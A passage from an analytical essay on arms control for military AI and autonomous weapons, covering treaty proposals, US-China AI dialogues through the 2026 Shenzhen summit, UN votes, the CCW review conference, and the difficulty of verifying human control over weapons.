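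| Drone that hunts tanks after losing its radio link | Restricted, and perhaps useless | Its users can't intervene, so it might have to stop when the link fails |

The ICRC's ban would be much wider than China's. China's would cover only weapons that have all five features in its definition, whereas the ICRC's would cover any weapon that meets either of two tests. Under the ICRC's proposal, a strict requirement that people be able to intervene would make the tank-hunting drone much less useful in a war with heavy jamming, like Ukraine's.

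Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others. In October 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. Austria has led much of the diplomacy and hosted an international conference on the subject in Vienna in April 2024. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers 2026) described the November 2026 talks in Geneva as a discussion of what could become the basis for a treaty, which is far short of a finished one.

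A treaty is meant to reduce the advantage a state expects from arming alone, which is the hardest cause of racing to address. If states that broke the rules lost trade, allies or access to technology, that advantage would shrink. A prisoner's dilemma could then become a stag hunt, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the others show it too. This would work only if other states noticed violations and were willing to respond. Dodge and Hochberg expect that only the United States would obey such a treaty.

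Supporters of a treaty often answer with the example of landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, yet most of the world stopped making and trading them. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine has weakened this argument. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have left the treaty since 2025 because they think they may need mines against a Russian attack. Stigma seems to have worked best on countries that didn't expect to fight a large army. A treaty without the great powers might keep autonomous weapons out of many smaller wars but do little about the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

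A separate objection is that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Trump's memorandum mentions precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians" as a benefit of AI. The ICRC's proposal could allow autonomous weapons to attack a missile launcher or a radar, but not a person, because the ICRC thinks it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide to attack someone, however accurate it is.

### Disagreements among allies

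Western governments disagree over binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand want to negotiate a treaty. In 2022, France, Germany and several other European countries proposed that states outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. Few armies want a weapon that no commander controls, so this ban would be easier to accept than the ICRC's but would change less.

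The United States has preferred to build on existing law. In 2023 it proposed draft articles with Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The articles would prohibit, for example, autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians, which are already illegal. The proposal has the same weakness as China's narrow definition. American diplomats can reply that stating how existing law applies to these weapons at least makes it harder for a government to blame the software.

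Some of these disagreements follow from geography. Poland, which borders Russia and Belarus, signed the American draft and left the landmine treaty. Ireland and New Zealand have no comparable neighbour, and Austria and Belgium are also better placed than Poland to ask for strict limits. A country's view of a treaty may therefore depend more on whether it expects to need the weapons than on how much it values human control, as the structural view would predict.

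### Marking military AI

Proposals to regulate the most advanced AI have to deal with a technology that companies develop for general use. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has few uses and needs facilities that satellites can see, but the same AI model can do both civilian and military work. Inspectors checking compliance with a limit on AI would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets, which few governments would allow.

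Vaynman and Volpe would therefore make military AI recognisable rather than try to limit AI itself. They propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would set common standards and shut out those who ignored them. Military systems might have to carry a watermark that others could verify, run on distinct hardware or follow special safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments would pay more for systems that met the standards and help with the cost, and companies outside the group could lose valuable markets.

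If the members agreed to run targeting models only on specially marked chips, a company building an enormous data centre with ordinary chips could show that it wasn't preparing for war. A rival government would then have less reason to cut off the company's supplies or speed up its own programmes. This would address Kot's problem of telling civilian AI from military AI.

The obvious objection is that a hostile government would run its targeting model on the unmarked chips. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the companies would risk losing foreign customers if anyone exposed them. That might restrain a firm with large exports, but Kot notes that Chinese companies can't easily refuse the state, and after the Anthropic dispute Chinese planners may doubt that American companies can either. A cartel would also require both governments to separate commercial and military AI, which they are now combining.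 Trump's memorandum, for example, tells agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI for national security.

Marking military AI would also make it easier to attack. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, looks at how a country could keep a rival that feared being left behind from attacking its AGI project. It could protect or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or make waiting more attractive than attacking, for example by offering openness or shared technology. Hiding facilities is the opposite of marking them. Sharing technology would fit better with a cartel, but a government that believed the winner would dominate the world would be reluctant to share much.

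Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats instead. In a 2025 paper they argued that a state close to dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this fear could deter every state from seeking it. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Schmidt and Wang support this deterrent against reckless racing even though they had earlier urged Washington to spend more on military AI. A country can usually tell who has fired a missile at it, but Mueller warns that it may not know who was responsible for a cyberattack or sabotage, which makes a threat to retaliate less convincing. A government might also mistake an ordinary software failure for an attack.

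## What the great powers have agreed and whether it can be checked

The American and Chinese governments have both publicly promised to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to Scott Bessent, their presidents agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, but China's published account of that meeting doesn't mention this. None of these agreements is a treaty or includes a way to check compliance, and Russia is not a party to any of them.

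### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two governments held no second round while Biden was in office.

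The two presidents made more progress when they met in Lima that November. They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear commitment in their published accounts of the meeting.

The commitment requires only that a person decide whether to launch. AI may still be used to detect incoming missiles, estimate whether an attack is real and recommend a response. The commitment would be met even if a president had five minutes to act on a computer's warning.

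### Two texts for one agreement

The subject came up again in September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their teams discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations. The Americans proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent as wanting the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

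The two governments then announced the result in slightly different words, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November 2026, and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents".

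President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology, so the American and Chinese texts probably mean the same thing. But researchers reserve "superintelligence" for something much more powerful. If an ordinary targeting program hit the wrong ship, the Chinese text would plainly cover it, while the American text would seem to cover it only to readers who knew how Trump uses the term.

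China's account of the leaders' meeting also said that AI "must be kept under human control". It did not mention weapons. Three days after the visit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to continue the talks, but that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

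### Did the dialogue meet?

A Chinese official involved in the negotiations said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described those problems. The two governments first had to agree on what counted as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if one side failed to report. The commentary warned that the channel could not remain a verbal promise.

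That would make the channel stricter than anything Washington has described. But Yuyuan Tantian's examples are of AI models that escape or get out of control, and the commentary never mentions weapons. If the negotiators have the same cases in mind, the channel might not cover a collision between two drones at sea. The officials who set it up deal mainly with trade and finance, but a useful warning about a weapon would have to come from the armed forces.

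On November 10 Bessent said the two countries had begun setting up the dialogue channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the Shenzhen summit to move the dialogue forward and said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

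There is no clear sign that the November round took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri published five days after the Shenzhen summit, had a caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November. The officials may have met quietly, or counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the round. If they let the date pass, that would be a small disappointment but an informative one, because holding a meeting is about the easiest promise to keep and for outsiders to check.

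### Shenzhen in two accounts

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent described their agreement on military AI to CNBC in three ways. According to AsiaOne, he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

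The first promise would apply to every shot that a machine decides to fire. The third would apply only to the start of a large operation, so machines could choose targets once a person had ordered the operation.

China's account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view of what they should do and doesn't mention military decisions. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

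Chinese officials may think that Xi's sentence already covers the armed forces, since China has said for years that people should control weapons, or they may not want to commit the military before the two sides have settled the details. Bessent may also have described a friendly conversation as an agreement. His account is specific and he had just returned from the summit, so the presidents probably discussed the subject. But in Lima both governments published the same commitment, while the only detailed account of Shenzhen comes from one American official in a television interview.

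Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen that day, and the three presidents issued a joint declaration. In the full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

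### Signatures and votes

The three powers have had more chances to commit themselves alongside other countries. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on military AI, and each of the first three ended with a document that states could voluntarily endorse.

| Summit | United States | China | Russia | States that joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Joined | Joined | Did not join | About 60 |
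| Seoul, September 2024 | Joined | Did not join | Did not join | About 60 |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not join | Did not join | Did not join | 35 of 85 attending |

The Hague document was a general call for responsible use. The Seoul document was more specific and called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the Seoul document in September 2024 but agreed to a similar principle on nuclear weapons with Biden two months later, so it was presumably objecting to something else in the document or to the forum. The hosts did not invite Russia to the Hague summit because of its invasion of Ukraine.

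The General Assembly of the United Nations has also voted on the subject. Its resolutions don't bind anyone, but they show where governments stand.

| Resolution | United States | China | Russia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained | Against | 152 to 4 |
| Military AI, December 2024 | For | For | Against | 159 to 2 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against | 164 to 6 |

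Russia's position has been consistent. The United States changed its position after Trump returned to office, even though the basic facts about the technology and China had changed little. China has supported general principles on military AI but has avoided committing itself on autonomous weapons, even in the years when the United States was willing to vote for a resolution and China would not have been acting alone.

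### The word "negotiate"

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. The seven countries leading the push for a binding treaty, including Austria, wanted the conference to authorise negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such a treaty or were open to one. Løvold reported that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", and under the consensus rule its objection alone was enough to block authorisation.

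The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The experts will draft the rules before states decide whether to make them binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

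Experts can write a complete treaty text without calling the work negotiation. But the word "negotiate" would have committed states to seeking an agreement. Without that commitment, any state that wants to stop an agreement can wait until the text is finished and then object.

Russia objected to the procedure and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In a 2024 paper to the CCW, it insisted that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It has also argued that each state should choose its own form of human control. Jamming is common in its war in Ukraine, so a rule requiring a working link between a drone and its operator would seriously hamper Russian forces.

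The United States said it preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Nine months earlier it had declined to join the voluntary declaration at A Coruña, so its objection can't be only to binding rules. The Trump administration dislikes most international rules on AI, and its own policy already calls for human judgment. American and Russian refusals also make each other easier to defend, since each country could argue that it makes little sense to negotiate limits the other would ignore.

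China's position is harder to establish. Jurist names the United States and Russia as opponents but doesn't mention China, which was not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations either. China's paper of November 2025 favoured keeping the subject in the CCW and deciding by consensus. It got both in Geneva without having to cast a visible veto. China may have been willing to accept a stronger mandate, but it never had to show whether it was, because Russia and the United States were opposed.

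### When arms control works

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth examine why some past attempts to limit weapons succeeded. They think a ban on all military AI is unachievable, but that limits on particular uses may be possible.

States first have to want the limit. Scharre and Lamberth say this depends on how a weapon's military value compares with how horrible people think it is, for example because it causes needless suffering or makes war more likely. Countries have found it much harder to give up weapons that win battles than to give up blinding lasers, which seemed cruel and which armies could replace with other ways to disable an enemy soldier.

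For a limit to hold, states need to want it and share a clear idea of what they are giving up. They also have to be able to comply, check that others are complying, and respond if someone cheats.

The first two conditions can ruin an agreement that everyone supports. Before the Second World War the main naval powers accepted that a submarine should not sink a merchant ship until the crew was safe. The rule collapsed because a submarine that surfaced to help sailors was easy to ram or shoot. In the summer of 1940 Germany and Britain both held back from bombing the centre of each other's capital until German aircraft dropped bombs on central London in August, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night. Even an accidental breach can end a limit if the other side can't tell that it was an accident or doesn't care.

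Formal inspections matter less than one might expect. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war, had none. The main powers in Europe still did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, partly because each side would have noticed at once and could have retaliated with gas. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections either, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons programme after signing it. The difference was roughly that nobody outside the Soviet Union could see into its laboratories.

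### Missiles and software

Missiles are well suited to inspection because they are large, can be made in only a limited number of places, and take years to replace once a country destroys its stock. The American and Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's factories. Soviet inspectors lived in Utah for years and checked vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile as they left a plant there.

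Software has none of these advantages. Engineers can copy it in seconds and send it out of the factory over a network. They can also change it after the inspectors leave, so that a drone that waited for permission to attack one day attacks without it the next, though it would look the same.

Showing inspectors the code would not prove compliance either. Even developers can't predict everything a modern AI model will do by examining it. Inspectors would have to test the model in many situations, and might miss the one that mattered. A government would also be reluctant to allow such inspections, because a rival that could examine a targeting system would learn how to fool it. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with warhead designs, but they can count warheads without learning how they work.

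Human control is especially hard to inspect because it depends on how people use a machine as well as how the machine works. Sailors can set the Phalanx gun to fire automatically or only when an operator orders it to. An inspector who found a ship's gun in the second mode could not tell from that how the crew would set it in a war.

Even nuclear arms control, the easy case, has become difficult. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026 (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). The treaty had allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but Russia stopped taking part three years before it ended. The two countries knew how to count each other's missiles, but that did not preserve the agreement once relations broke down.

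### Proposals for checking

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could limit the features of a weapon that inspectors can see rather than its intelligence. A treaty might restrict the size, range or payload of uncrewed aircraft. A small drone that can carry only a camera can't kill many people, however advanced its software. But such limits would also ban many drones that a person controls at every moment, and armies would not give those up.

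A second approach is to keep records of each attack. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes a version of this. Each time a weapon fired, its owner would store the sensor data and the operator's commands. The owner would then compute a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and send only the hash to an international body. The body could not reconstruct the secret data from the hash. If another country later complained about an attack, the owner could show the stored file to investigators, who would compute the hash again and compare it with the one the body had received.

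Suppose China accused the United States of letting a drone decide by itself to sink a patrol boat. The Americans could produce a record of an officer approving the shot, and a matching hash would show that nobody had edited the file since the day of the attack. That would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't prove that the original record was true. A program could have issued the approval in an officer's name. A country could also decline to record an embarrassing attack, and investigators could detect the missing record only if they knew about the attack from another source. The targeting logs that the Senate Armed Services Committee wants would be a natural starting point for such records, although the committee wants them for American use.

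Much of the recent work concerns computer chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance with rules on the most advanced AI. Some use security features built into chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. The methods are largely independent, so if one failed, another might still catch a violation. They add that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

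These methods apply to systems that use thousands of expensive chips in data centres. They might one day show whether a country was training a huge model, which matters for an agreement on superintelligence. They would not show whether an attack drone needs human permission to fire, because a drone's software can run on a single small processor.

Intelligence services can also learn some things without anyone's consent by watching exercises, reading training manuals, recruiting informants and monitoring radio signals. If jamming cuts a drone's link and the drone then attacks a moving vehicle it could not have seen before the link was cut, no operator can have approved that specific target. This would be evidence about one drone on one occasion, and a government could still argue that an officer had authorised attacks on all vehicles in the area.

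### What would breach the Shenzhen understanding?

The understanding does fairly well on the first of Scharre and Lamberth's tests. No general wants a computer to start a major operation without orders, so neither country gives up much by promising not to allow it. Both can also comply easily. The problems start with clarity, because Bessent's first and third wordings lead to different answers in most realistic cases.

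| Event | A person involved in "any military decisions" | A person involved in launching a "major military operation" | Who could tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software starts an invasion without orders | Breach | Breach | Leaders of the attacking country, while others would see only an invasion |
| An officer launches 500 drones that choose their own targets | Probably a breach | No breach | Possibly an enemy that jammed the drones' links |
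| An officer approves 80 targets an hour that software has selected | No breach | No breach | Only the officer's own side |
| A warship in automatic mode shoots down an aircraft | Probably a breach | Depends on what counts as "major" | The ship's crew |
| Defensive software disables a power grid by itself | Breach | Probably a breach | Perhaps only the country that owns the software |

The officer in the third case has 45 seconds for each target. Neither wording forbids this, because a person is involved in every decision, but the officer may be doing little more than clicking. Sun Chenghao's complaint about "symbolic oversight" applies here. This case is also the closest in the table to what armies do now.

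The other country could not be sure of finding out in any of these cases. It may be more dangerous that a country could not quickly prove a breach was accidental. If American software shut down a Chinese power station by mistake, the United States would have no quick way to prove that nobody had ordered it. It would have to admit to a breach to show that it had not meant to attack, and a government that had ordered the attack could also blame the software.

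There is also no agreed response to a breach, and neither president has described one. A country that thought the other was cheating could stop complying too, but it could have acted the same way without any agreement.

### Promises that nobody can check

A promise could still matter if it changed what each government expected of the other. In the first stag hunt described earlier, a government holds back if it thinks the chance that its rival will arm is below one third. Suppose it puts the chance at 40 percent, and the rival then promises restraint. If a rival that planned to arm would make the promise as readily as one that didn't, the government's estimate stays at 40 percent and it arms.

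But suppose that only half of the rivals that planned to arm would make the promise, because making it would embarrass them later or cause trouble with their own generals. Out of 100 possible rivals, 60 would promise and mean it, and 20 of the other 40 would promise and arm anyway. The chance that a rival that has promised will arm is 20 in 80, or 25 percent. The government now holds back, although it can't check whether the rival is keeping its promise.

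By this reasoning, a promise is worth more when an insincere government would find it harder to make. Under Bessent's narrow wording, the Shenzhen understanding is very easy to make because it forbids only something that neither army wants to do, so it should change expectations very little. Baliga and Sjöström's model is a reason not to dismiss it completely, because in it non-binding talk can prevent an arms race. But that result depends on different kinds of government saying different things, and here both have said much the same thing.

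The closest precedent is the September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks to help its companies. They set up no inspections. The following year the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement may have helped for a while, and American companies could at least see when someone had broken into their networks, but outsiders have no similar way to see how the Chinese army supervises its drones.

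Croucher gives a harsher example, the January 2022 declaration in which the leaders of five nuclear powers, including Putin, said that a nuclear war must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. It has not used them, so it has not violated the wording of the declaration. But any government that had taken the declaration as a sign of Russia's peaceful intentions would have been badly wrong.

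An unverifiable promise can also do harm by creating false confidence. A navy that believed humans controlled every Chinese boat might mistake an autonomous boat's sudden turn for a deliberate threat.

The two governments could make their promise more believable without letting inspectors in. Each could publish a definition of human involvement and write it into rules that its officers must follow. The United States could do this in its overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 and in the defence bill before Congress. Outsiders can read American law, and a president who wanted to change it would have to do so in public. China's military rules are mostly secret and no independent court enforces them, so Beijing would find it harder to commit itself this way. Advance notice of deployments, which Sun has proposed, might suit it better, since the United States could compare the notices with what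 its satellites and ships observed.

As a smaller step, Trump and Xi could issue the Shenzhen understanding as a single text in English and Chinese when they meet in Miami. That would establish that China had agreed to it and which of Bessent's three versions the two countries meant, but it would not make the understanding verifiable.
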